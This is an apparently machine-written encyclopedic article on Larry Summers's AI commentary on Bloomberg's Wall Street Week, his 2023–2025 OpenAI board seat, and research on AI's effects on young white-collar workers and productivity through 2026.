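# Larry Summers on AI and OpenAI's Governance in His Bloomberg Wall Street Week Interviews, 2023–2025

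## The program, the economist and OpenAI's board

Larry Summers, the economist and former US Treasury Secretary, was for years a regular guest on Wall Street Week, Bloomberg Television's weekly finance program. From 2023, some of his interviews there with the host, David Westin, covered artificial intelligence (AI). Summers joined the board of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, in November 2023. He gave up the seat in November 2025, as Metz (2025) reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*. The interviews matter mainly because Summers was an OpenAI director while he answered questions about AI, and at least once about OpenAI itself, on a program that paid him as a contributor.

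### Wall Street Week and Summers's slot

In early 2020 Bloomberg revived Wall Street Week, a name Louis Rukeyser had made famous on American public television from 1970. Westin, a lawyer who ran ABC News from 1997 to 2010, hosts the new version, which Bloomberg also releases as a podcast. An edition runs a little over half an hour and contains several conversations, mostly with fund managers, chief executives and economists.

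Summers appeared on Wall Street Week almost from the start. *Explorez tous les épisodes de Wall Street Week*, a French-language catalogue of the podcast's descriptions, lists him in a February 2020 edition, and by that April Bloomberg was billing him as a "special contributor". His appearances then became nearly weekly. An English-language catalogue from the same site, *Explore every episode of the podcast Wall Street Week*, has descriptions for 37 regular editions between July 22, 2022 and April 14, 2023, and Summers features in all of them, though two were holiday compilations. He usually commented on the week's economic news, such as the jobs figures, inflation and what the Federal Reserve would do next.

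Summers appeared less often in 2024, in eight of 23 sampled editions. In the spring of 2025, with tariffs and the Trump administration's fight with Harvard in the headlines, he appeared six weeks in a row, according to listings on Amazon's Audible. Bloomberg paid him for well over a year while he sat on OpenAI's board. Bloomberg News, in *Larry Summers Says OpenAI Technology ‘Extraordinarily Important’* (2023), called him a "paid contributor to Bloomberg TV" in the week he joined the board, and Harvard Kennedy School (2025) reproduced a video description from April 2025 that used the same phrase.

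### Summers before OpenAI

Summers was Treasury Secretary under President Clinton from 1999 to 2001 and president of Harvard University from 2001 to 2006. In 2009 and 2010 he directed President Obama's National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy. He then went back to teaching at Harvard.

When OpenAI appointed Summers to its board, Axios recalled in *Who is Larry Summers, the controversial pick to join OpenAI's board* that he had led the push to deregulate derivatives while at the Treasury. These financial contracts later played a central part in the 2008 crisis. Axios also quoted Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, who took the appointment as proof that OpenAI was not serious about humanity's interests. Hauser's comment is more a judgment of Summers's politics than evidence of how he would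 act as a director. But the derivatives history is relevant to the job, because OpenAI's board would have to deal with governments that were deciding how far to regulate the company.

Technology firms had sought out Summers long before OpenAI did. In November 2023 he was a director of Block, a payments company; Doma Holdings, a property-technology firm; and Skillsoft, a software company, according to *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class’* (Confino, 2023). Since 2011 he had also been a special adviser to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI. He had taken no public part in the venture firm's recent investments, according to *Larry Summers Jumps to Center of AI Stage With OpenAI Board Seat* (Bloomberg News, 2023). The role still tied him to an investor in OpenAI, whose directors were not there to serve investors.

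Summers had said little about AI, and most of it concerned jobs. Bloomberg News noted that in 2018 he disputed a claim by Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury Secretary, that American workers had at least half a century before AI could replace them. He answered in a Washington Post article that "the robots are coming". The same year he warned of economic catastrophe if the United States lost its lead in AI and biotechnology to China.

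ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Within weeks Summers told Bloomberg TV that it could be "the most important general purpose technology since the wheel or fire". In economics, a general-purpose technology is one that spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. It first took over work from gaslight and steam engines, and engineers then used it to build machines that steam could never have run, such as the refrigerator and the computer. Taken literally, Summers's remark meant that ChatGPT could be more important than electricity. He would not have a role at OpenAI for another 11 months.

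### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit charity. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Donations could not pay for the computing power this research needed, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a subsidiary business that could take investors' money.

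The business was a "capped-profit" company. Investors in the first round, in 2019, could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI said it expected lower caps for later rounds. Whatever the business earned beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit.

Investors also had very little say. Shareholders in an ordinary company elect the directors and can vote them out, but a nonprofit's board governed OpenAI's business. The directors chose their own successors, and their duty was to the mission, not to investors. Microsoft, by far the largest backer with a reported $13 billion committed, had no seat or vote on the board.

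The board also had the right to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. This decision had financial consequences because Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. About a year after Summers joined the board, the podcaster Joseph Walker told him in a non-Bloomberg interview, *Larry Summers — AGI and the Next Industrial Revolution*, that if OpenAI succeeded, Summers would be "one of nine people in the room who determines whether that has happened".

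On paper, a few board members with no duty to investors could overrule everyone who had paid for the technology. Nobody knew until November 2023 whether they could do so in practice.

### The firing and return of Sam Altman

The board had six members that month. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Three other directors had left earlier in the year and the board had not replaced them, so four votes made a majority.

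On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders used those four votes to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned the same day. In their statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no details. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

Investors and staff pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. Talks failed on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research team at Microsoft. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted for the firing.

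Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under an "initial board" of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and a former chair of Twitter, was its chair. D'Angelo was the only previous director to stay on. Summers was the third member, as The Hill reported in *Larry Summers pulled into OpenAI drama as new board member*. Altman had asked for a board seat during the talks but did not get one, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Confino cited.

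The old directors had the legal power to fire Altman without any investor's consent, and they used it. But they could not keep him out, because the staff were ready to continue their work at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, and Microsoft was ready to take them. OpenAI's structure did not change that week. Taylor, D'Angelo and Summers took over every power the old board had held, including the power to choose all later directors. Bloomberg News expected Summers to help recruit a fuller board and sort out the company's governance, and reported that Altman and Microsoft might both get seats.

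The reason for choosing Summers was less clear. He had deep connections in Washington and on Wall Street, which the old board lacked, but no background in the technology, and Confino called him the surprise addition. Summers would not tell Axios why he had joined, how long he meant to stay or what he hoped to achieve. He joined the board in the last days of November. On Friday, December 1, he returned to his regular spot on the program, where Westin could ask him such questions on air.

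### Which interviews dealt with AI

Most of these interviews have a written record of only a sentence or two of podcast description. Two certainly aired on Wall Street Week and dealt with AI or OpenAI. The description from Bloomberg (2023) says that in the first, on July 21, 2023, Summers debated the "distributional consequences" of AI, meaning who gains from it and who loses, with Steve Rattner, the chief executive of the investment firm Willett Advisors. Bloomberg Talks, a podcast that republishes single interviews from Bloomberg's television programs, also released the conversation as a clip of about six and a half minutes, *Summers and Rattner on the Future of AI* (2023). The second aired on December 1, 2023, and Bloomberg News reported on it. Summers discussed OpenAI in that segment, along with the legacies of Henry Kissinger and the investor Charlie Munger, who had both died that week.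 The full edition ran 34 minutes and had two other guests.

Two earlier conversations probably belong on the list. Harvard Kennedy School, where Summers was a professor in these years, keeps short descriptions of his television appearances. According to these, he discussed China's loosening of its Covid restrictions and then ChatGPT on December 9, 2022 (Harvard Kennedy School, 2022). On April 7, 2023, he covered the March jobs report, the Federal Reserve, the tax authority's move to digital filing and the threat ChatGPT posed to "the cognitive class" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2023). Bloomberg's news story on his views that day, *Larry Summers says the good jobs numbers don’t tell the whole story* (Anstey, 2023), led with the risk of recession.

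The school does not name the program in either case, but these were very likely the Wall Street Week interviews. Summers was on the show on both dates, and the podcast descriptions match the main subjects, China's Covid policy in December and the Fed in April. Yet AI appears in neither podcast description, so its absence from a later one is weak evidence that Westin and Summers did not discuss it.

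In Bloomberg's undated clip *Larry Summers Talks Retail and AI*, Summers tells Westin that generative AI differs from other technologies because it can improve itself, and argues for a strong government role in making sure that people use it for good. Bloomberg launched Bloomberg Talks in June 2023, so the clip is unlikely to be older than that. The description introduces him only as a former Treasury Secretary, but the clip could still date from after his OpenAI appointment, because Bloomberg often left OpenAI out when it introduced him. For the edition of June 21, 2024, for example, Bloomberg (2024) called him a former Treasury Secretary and "Wall Street Week contributor". That edition is the doubtful entry in the table, since its description mentions Summers discussing tariffs but not AI.

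| Date | Subject | Surviving record | On Wall Street Week? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 9, 2022 | ChatGPT as a historic invention | Video description (Harvard Kennedy School); quotation in a news report (Bloomberg News) | Probably; neither source names the program |
| April 7, 2023 | ChatGPT and white-collar jobs | Video description (Harvard Kennedy School) | Probably; the source does not name the program |
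| July 21, 2023 | Who gains and who loses from AI, with Steve Rattner | Podcast description (Bloomberg); audio clip (Bloomberg) | Yes |
| December 1, 2023 | OpenAI and his new seat on its board | News report (Bloomberg News); podcast description | Yes |
| Undated, probably June 2023 or later | AI's self-improvement; the role of government | Podcast description (Bloomberg) | Unconfirmed; Westin was the interviewer |
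| June 21, 2024 | Tariffs; no confirmed AI content | Podcast description (Bloomberg) | Yes |

Some editions have fuller records. A transcript of the June 2, 2023 program is online, for example, but according to the description from Bloomberg (2023), Sam Palmisano, the former head of IBM, discussed how big AI might become, while Summers discussed the Federal Reserve.

That division of labor became the pattern once Summers was an OpenAI director. On January 5, 2024, five weeks after the OpenAI interview, he reacted to the jobs numbers, and the MIT economist David Autor explained what to expect from generative AI. On August 9, 2024, Summers spoke about a surge in stock market volatility, and Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, described an AI arms race already under way. There is nothing about AI in the descriptions of his six appearances in April and May 2025. In July, *One Big Beautiful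 Bill, Wine Tariffs, Wearable Technology, Monetary Policy & AI* (2025) included a segment on AI and monetary policy, but the part credited to Summers was about President Trump's tax and spending law.

The latest known edition featuring Summers is *Larry Summers on the Fed, Argentina Elections, Hinton on AI, Trump’s H-1B Fee* (2025), dated November 1, less than three weeks before news of his resignation from OpenAI's board. Summers talked about interest rates. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, warned that efforts to build smarter machines were moving faster than efforts to control them.

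## 2023: white-collar jobs and the first interview as a director

In April 2023, seven months before he joined OpenAI's board, Summers said that ChatGPT was "coming for the cognitive class", meaning people who earn their living by knowledge and judgment. He repeated the claim in December as an OpenAI director.

### The claim and its reasoning

Summers made the claim at least twice that April. According to a later Bloomberg News report, he predicted on Bloomberg TV that ChatGPT would replace what doctors do, "hearing symptoms and making diagnoses", before it changed what nurses do, and that it would change the work of traders before that of salespeople. He very probably said this in the April 7 interview, which Anstey places on Wall Street Week.

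The other version was a post on Twitter, now X. In the passage that Confino quoted, Summers used the same example of doctors and described the nurse's part as "helping patients get up and handle themselves in the hospital". He did not mention traders or salespeople in that passage.

A doctor making a diagnosis takes in information and gives a judgment, both of which a chatbot can do in words, but getting a patient out of bed takes a body. Salespeople are protected for a different reason, because their work depends on dealing with people. In a Bloomberg interview that Confino quoted without a date, Summers said AI could be "much more of a threat to IQ than it is to EQ", meaning emotional intelligence. He added that earlier technologies had threatened the jobs of people doing routine work, such as cotton pickers, typists and telephone operators. He thought some of the "hysteria" about AI arose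 because "the people who write articles and their friends" were now at risk.

This argument is about which workers AI will affect first, not how many jobs will disappear. It is also about tasks rather than whole jobs, and a doctor who spends less time on diagnosis might see more patients. Summers was more cautious about timing in a 2023 interview with Ian Bremmer, which was not on Bloomberg. According to GZERO Media's *Larry Summers*, he expected "less impact than many people fear in most sectors over the next three years" and more over the next 10 or 15. In 2018 he had argued with Mnuchin about how soon AI would replace American workers, and by 2023 he also had a view about which workers it would affect first.

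### The July conversation with Steve Rattner

It is unclear whether Summers and Rattner disagreed on July 21 about who would gain from AI. Bloomberg called the conversation a debate in its notes for the full edition, but wrote only that the two men "discuss" AI's future in its notes for the separate clip. Neither set of notes includes either man's position.

Summers's April argument implies that if AI first makes the skills of doctors and traders less scarce, the gap between their pay and that of nurses and salespeople could narrow, even as the owners of the technology get richer. He welcomed a similar shift, though not in connection with AI, on a December 2023 conference call for Harvard Kennedy School alumni. Asked about a shortage of tradespeople, he said he liked the idea that they would have "more bargaining power than they did before". In 2022, he said on Bloomberg TV that there was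 "no assurance at all" that advances in AI would lead to progressive outcomes, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

### The dispute over his appointment

When Summers joined the board after Altman's firing and return, his critics objected mainly to his record in finance and government. Common Dreams quoted Hauser of the Revolving Door Project as saying that Summers promoted "cryptocurrency, inflation hysteria, and himself with equally misplaced ardor". Hauser feared that AI would be bad for "all but the richest and most opportunistic amongst us". On social media, the economist and journalist Nomi Prins blamed Summers for the 2008 financial crisis and called him "a dustbin for deregulation and recklessness".

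The regulatory part of this objection has a factual basis. Summers pushed to deregulate derivatives and fought colleagues over it, including Brooksley Born, then head of the futures regulator. On corporate ties, Axios reported that the hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid him $5.2 million in 2008 for working one day a week. He also advised the cryptocurrency firm Digital Currency Group and praised it for building "an important platform with great potential". New York's attorney general later sued the firm, alleging that it had defrauded more than 230,000 investors of more than $1 billion. Unlike a director, an adviser has no duty to oversee a company. Still, Summers had publicly vouched for a firm he was advising, which is a poor precedent for someone whose new job was oversight.

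The case for him rested on much of the same career and the contacts he had made in it. President Obama had considered him for chair of the Federal Reserve, and President Biden had sought his advice. OpenAI's previous directors had just lost a fight with their staff and their largest backer, and a former Treasury Secretary would be harder to ignore. He also knew from working in government how it makes rules for a powerful industry. His critics would answer that he had used that knowledge to keep the rules light. Neither his supporters nor his critics had much evidence of how he would oversee an AI company.

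### The December 1 interview

Bloomberg billed the December 1 segment of Wall Street Week as a discussion of Summers's "opportunity to help oversee OpenAI". A short Bloomberg News report preserves five points from the discussion.

Summers called OpenAI's work "extraordinarily important", and probably everyone on both sides of the November dispute would have agreed. A director who believes this could want to release new models faster or hold them back, so the remark is little help in predicting how he would vote.

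Summers said OpenAI needed to operate as a "corporation with a conscience". That would add to the duties of directors who answer to shareholders, but OpenAI's directors already had a stricter obligation because their legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission. "Conscience" is a vaguer standard than the one Summers had just accepted, and the report has no statement from him on what the board should do when conscience and revenue conflict. He was more specific on the Harvard call later that month, when he called it "a prudent step" that OpenAI's structure did not tie every strong incentive to profit, but said this did not excuse government for "abdicating from its responsibility".

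His most concrete statement was that OpenAI "has to be prepared to cooperate with key government officials" on regulation, national security and the development of technology. After saying this on television, he could hardly support stonewalling a regulator. But cooperation could mean anything from answering officials' questions to letting them test a model and block its release, and a company can cooperate with regulators while lobbying for weak rules. "National security" is just as vague, since it might mean keeping technology away from China or selling it to the Pentagon. *OpenAI Has A New Tool For Generating Video* (2024), a Revolving Door Project blog post, pointed out that OpenAI changed its policy on military use within three months.

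On the Harvard call, Summers said that if one country regulated AI too strictly, the work could move to places with no rules, leaving everyone less safe. He also warned that competition between countries could become a race to the bottom, as it had in banking, and wanted early international cooperation. These views are consistent, although the first could be used to object to almost any national rule.

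When asked on Wall Street Week whether he had a plan for governing OpenAI safely, Summers replied, "I've been on the job two days." His onboarding packet was due that weekend. It was a fair answer, and a detailed plan at that stage would have been more worrying. He could still have said what he meant to look into, such as whether the board had enough independent information about the models. On the Harvard call he again declined to discuss the company. He said he was still reading the packet and that, even if he knew more, "there'd be limits on what was appropriate to say", which would remain true for as long as he was a director.

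Finally, he stood by his April claim, which Bloomberg News paraphrased more mildly as a prediction that AI could replace some white-collar jobs. This was frank for a director talking about his own company's product. But he gave no number or date, and the report does not mention whether he thought OpenAI owed anything to the people it might put out of work.

### White-collar employment since 2022

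The closest test of the claim is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The August 2026 version follows a fixed set of employers from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million workers in any month. The economists sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure, meaning how far a language model could take over their tasks, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

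| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |

For every 100 young workers in the more exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. There would have been 110 if their numbers had kept pace with those of young people in other jobs, so the shortfall is 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but did not dismiss more of them from those jobs than from others.

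Part of this fits what Summers said. Young workers lost the most ground in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright rather than to help with it. They also did worse in work that relies on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, as much of medical diagnosis does. But experienced members of the cognitive class have so far kept their jobs. The exposed occupations also include less elite ones, such as receptionists, bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks, who have more in common with Summers's typists and telephone operators than with his doctors. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, highlights customer service representatives alongside software developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a clear gap in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, and there it extended to workers as old as 30.

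They do not claim that AI caused the gap. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the relative decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations halved, from 18 percentage points to 9. This adjustment may remove some of AI's own effect, because AI is good at what formal education teaches. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey, a figure statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet the two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. These industries are close to what Summers had in mind, so this is the best evidence for his claim.

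In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) blame interest rates instead. They examined 238 million American job postings and found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve began raising rates that March. Many of the exposed jobs are in finance, information and professional services, which the economists consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

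They also explain how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year it hires nobody and fires nobody. The group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds are hired. Each older group stays the same size, because workers from the group below replace those who age out. In the real data, postings for junior and senior jobs fell roughly in parallel.

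The objection is stronger for 2022 and early 2023, when few firms could have reorganized around a chatbot, than for later years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then fell back. But by November 2022 those occupations had only returned to their earlier position relative to other jobs, and they fell about 18 points further afterwards. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates made almost no difference, although the measure they used reflects manufacturing and construction better than office work. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

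At the Dallas Fed, Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also found that exposure was linked to falling employment only among younger workers, and concluded that the effect on overall unemployment was slight. Johnston and Makridis compared the same industries across American states and got a more positive result. According to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, they found that a local industry with one standard deviation more exposure had about 7% more output and 4% more employment. Both findings can be right, since an industry can grow while hiring fewer beginners.

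National figures show no collapse of white-collar work. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (HRD America, 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI, compared with 319,000 new construction jobs tied to data centers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The layoff total goes back to May 2023, and only about 1,200 of the cuts came in October 2026 (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). The total averages about 5,000 layoffs a month, in a country where employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. The count depends on which layoffs companies choose to blame on AI, and it misses the people they never hired, the group in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the damage.

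Summers told Bremmer that AI would cause less disruption than people feared within three years and more later. That forecast has held up better than the slogan, and Goldman's economists now expect something similar. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that they think AI could displace one worker in 11, with most of the layoffs coming only when there is a recession. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) quoted their outlook for 2027, which puts the larger effects in later years.

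## 2024: how Summers compared AI with earlier technologies

On June 21, 2024, Summers told Westin that AI might bring as much change in his granddaughter's lifetime as his grandmother had seen in hers. He thought his own generation had seen less. He said AI differed from other technologies because it could improve itself, but that last-mile problems would slow its use, since a system that works most of the time may not be reliable enough to use without a person. Summers wanted public authorities to take a strong role, but warned that slowing AI for its own sake would "cede the field" to irresponsible developers and US adversaries.

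The interview probably aired in that day's edition of Wall Street Week. The undated clip *Larry Summers Talks Retail and AI* is probably from the same conversation, since Bloomberg's summary includes the same points about self-improvement and government. Summers gave more of his reasoning in longer interviews elsewhere.

### His grandmother's lifetime

Summers told the family story in detail in September 2025 on Markus' Academy, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier's webcast. His grandmother, who died in 1973, saw the arrival of electricity, cinema, radio, television and indoor plumbing. When she was born, almost every woman could expect to lose a child, a nephew or a niece, but by the end of her life this was rare. Flying from New York to Tokyo had come to take less time than the trip from New York to Miami once did. Summers's 70 years had brought computers, cell phones and bigger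 houses, but "vastly less change" in ordinary life. He saw "a substantial prospect" that, because of AI, his one-year-old granddaughter would live through change more like his grandmother's than his own.

The comparison with his grandmother's lifetime is the most modest one Summers made. In December 2022 he had ranked ChatGPT with the wheel and fire, and he compared AI to fire again at a lunch in Davos on January 21, 2025, according to Caixin's *AI Is a Breakthrough on Par With the Discovery of Fire* (2025). If AI brought as much change as his grandmother saw, the United States would only be returning to an earlier pace of change. Economic statistics might not fully reflect that change, because output per hour is a poor measure of gains such as fewer children dying.

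Summers was just as restrained about numbers in October 2024, when Walker asked whether AI could make the economy grow ten times faster. He thought a "substantial acceleration" was possible, but he found growth that fast, with productivity doubling every four years, "hard to imagine", partly because buildings take a certain amount of time to put up.

### Fire, electricity and computers

Summers gave Walker the shortest version of his main argument when he said that "fire doesn't make more fire, electricity doesn't make more electricity". Unlike a power station, an AI model can help researchers write code and run experiments for the next model, which can then help them more.

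The contrast is slightly overstated. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have used computers to design better computer chips for decades, but people still did nearly all the thinking. AI could differ in how much of the thinking it takes over. Summers was careful in estimating that share, telling Walker he would be surprised if AI were doing less than 25% or more than 75% of AI researchers' present tasks within five years. Walker suggested about half, but Summers would not agree.

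Summers used an argument about prices to answer people who expect AI self-improvement to make growth speed up every year without limit. When productivity in one industry rises very fast, its prices fall, and the industry becomes a smaller part of the economy unless people buy much more of its product. An industry that makes up 10% of the economy and improves by 10% a year adds one percentage point to overall growth. If its share falls to 2%, the same improvement adds only 0.2 points.

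Summers used the example of lighting, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus had studied. Productivity in lighting rose by 8% to 10% a year for many decades. Candlemaking was a significant industry in the nineteenth century, but nobody now thinks of lighting as an important sector. Summers expected more and more of the economy to consist of activities that need human company or take time, which would hold down average productivity growth.

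This argument is strong for a technology that transforms a few industries, but weaker for one that replaces "almost all forms of human labor", as Summers had said in March 2024 that AI might do within a generation. If AI could do nearly everything, the only slow sectors left would be those where customers insist on a person or where physical processes take time. Those sectors might still be large, but Summers did not explain why they would be.

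### The last mile and the forecast

Summers made the March remark at a Fortune forum in Hong Kong (Daniel, 2024, *Larry Summers, now an OpenAI board member, thinks AI could replace*). He did not expect AI to drive a "productivity miracle" in the next three to five years. His example of a last-mile problem was the driverless car. He said that tens of thousands of people or more had worked on it for years, but no taxi or truck driver had yet lost a job.

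A car that drives itself correctly 99% of the time still needs a driver for the whole trip, because nobody knows when the other 1% will come. Most of the labor savings therefore come only at the end of development. Until then, the engineers count as labor in the statistics but produce no measured output, so productivity can fall before it rises, a path economists call a J-curve.

Summers said in Hong Kong, and again with Walker, that "things take longer to happen than you think they will", and then happen faster than you thought they could. As a forecast, this is almost impossible to get wrong because it allows for both delay and unexpected speed. "Three to five years" is more useful because it rules out a miracle until some time between March 2027 and March 2029.

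By September 2025 he sounded more optimistic. Brunnermeier asked him about the Solow paradox, named after economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Summers replied that companies had been investing in computers for a decade or more when Solow said this, but were only two or three years into AI. He would not rule out a new Solow paradox, but thought it was too early to claim one.

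Summers preferred a comparison with 1995. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, correctly concluded from what businesses were telling him that productivity was about to speed up, before the data showed it, and set interest rates accordingly. Summers judged the anecdotes about AI to be stronger and more widespread than those Greenspan had. He added that there had been other times with plenty of anecdotes and no acceleration. This is the main weakness of the comparison, as people remember Greenspan's call because it was right.

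His tone changed more than his timetable. He gave no new date for a rise in productivity, and a rise beginning in 2027 would fit both his 2024 forecast and his 2025 remarks. But his view of AI self-improvement did change. In October 2024 he was guessing at what work AI researchers would hand over to AI in five years. Eleven months later he said leading AI companies expected AI to replace a substantial part of their programming and research staff on "horizons measured in months rather than years". He was now "open to", though not confident of, a very large acceleration in progress. As a director of one of those companies, he had better information than most economists and more reason to be optimistic.

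In October 2025 Zeballos-Roig, a Quartz reporter, asked Summers whether AI spending was heading for something like the dot-com crash. Summers said there were arguments for the comparison, but one could also argue that the economy was where it had been in 1997, when the expansion had "substantial room to run". He would not say which he believed, and advised people not to time markets. That was a sensible answer from a director of OpenAI, which depended on this investment. But the 1997 boom ended in the crash of 2000, so the comparison is less comforting than it sounds.

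### A one-time gain or lasting growth

Small differences in annual growth add up. After ten years, output per hour is about 16% higher if it grows 1.5% a year and about 31% higher if it grows 2.7% a year. But even after a decade of faster growth, the rate may still slow.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb to explain the difference. As workplaces installed bulbs, people could see better and had fewer accidents, so productivity grew faster. Once every workplace had them, productivity growth returned to its old rate, but the gains already made remained. The table applies this to the two growth rates above.

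| Yearly growth in output per hour | Total rise after 10 years | Total rise after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% throughout | 16% | 35% |
| 2.7% for 10 years, then 1.5% (one-time gain) | 31% | 51% |
| 2.7% throughout | 31% | 70% |

After ten years, nobody could tell the one-time gain from lasting growth from the totals alone, so the economists looked at the technology itself. They compared AI with the electric dynamo, which let factories reorganize and led to further inventions, and with the microscope, which made research more productive. They concluded that generative AI has features of both, which supports Summers, but warned that economies take a long time to absorb such technologies.

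Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist who had won a Nobel Prize days before the Walker interview, posed the more direct challenge to Summers. He had predicted that AI would raise productivity by a total of only about 0.6% over ten years. Summers objected that this prediction left out faster scientific progress and better decisions, and compared it with IBM's supposed forecast that the world would need five mainframe computers.

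Economists disagree partly because they start from different assumptions. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's forecast with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with different assumptions and got a very different result. Summers's objection goes further, because better assumptions about today's tasks would still miss discoveries that create new tasks. Such discoveries have begun. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, gives the resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, as an example of AI speeding up research. It will take much longer to learn how this affects output per hour.

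### Productivity figures through 2026

American output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone, but the longer average is a better guide because quarterly figures are volatile, and the bureau had just revised the second quarter's from 1.4% to 2.1%. Since late 2019 productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

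AI probably contributed little to this improvement. Carollo and colleagues concluded that most of the pickup came before generative AI and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, though they still think large and lasting effects are likely. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, as 冯 (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Annual growth of 2.2% instead of 1.5% over that period adds up to about five extra points, so AI would account for roughly a tenth of them.

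Furman explains the small effect in a way that is close to Summers's J-curve. He says some firms have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet benefited, most have not adopted it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have found ways to gain a lot. He expects growth of around 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more skeptical in the same article. He found that labor productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and equipment cannot explain. He also said things had got worse in 2026 as labor productivity slowed, but he was speaking in July, before the second-quarter revision and the strong third quarter. In October, Messer (2026) applied Solow's remark to AI in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* and argued that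 the gains would not appear until companies stopped using AI mainly to cut costs.

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, is more optimistic. She used the amount companies are investing in AI to infer how productive that investment must turn out to be. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), she said that even her moderate scenario adds about five percentage points of growth by 2030, similar in yearly terms to the computing boom of the 1990s. Her estimate reflects what investors expect more than what AI has done, and investors can be wrong. Wachter noted that companies laid too much fiber-optic cable in the 1990s, though the cables are now in use. AI could likewise bring lasting gains to the economy even if it is a bad investment for many shareholders.

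Summers predicted that AI would not bring an early miracle, and so far he has been right. Whether his comparison with Greenspan will hold is still uncertain, because productivity growth is higher than it was before 2020 but it isn't clear that AI is the cause.

### Can AI improve itself?

The evidence for self-improvement is stronger. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can design good experiments, using eight AI research problems such as how to choose training data. The model under test decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours. The standard for each problem was the best attempt by 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent.

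The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.15 to 4.37. Still, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling about every 14 months before that. A run with Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as one with a human expert.

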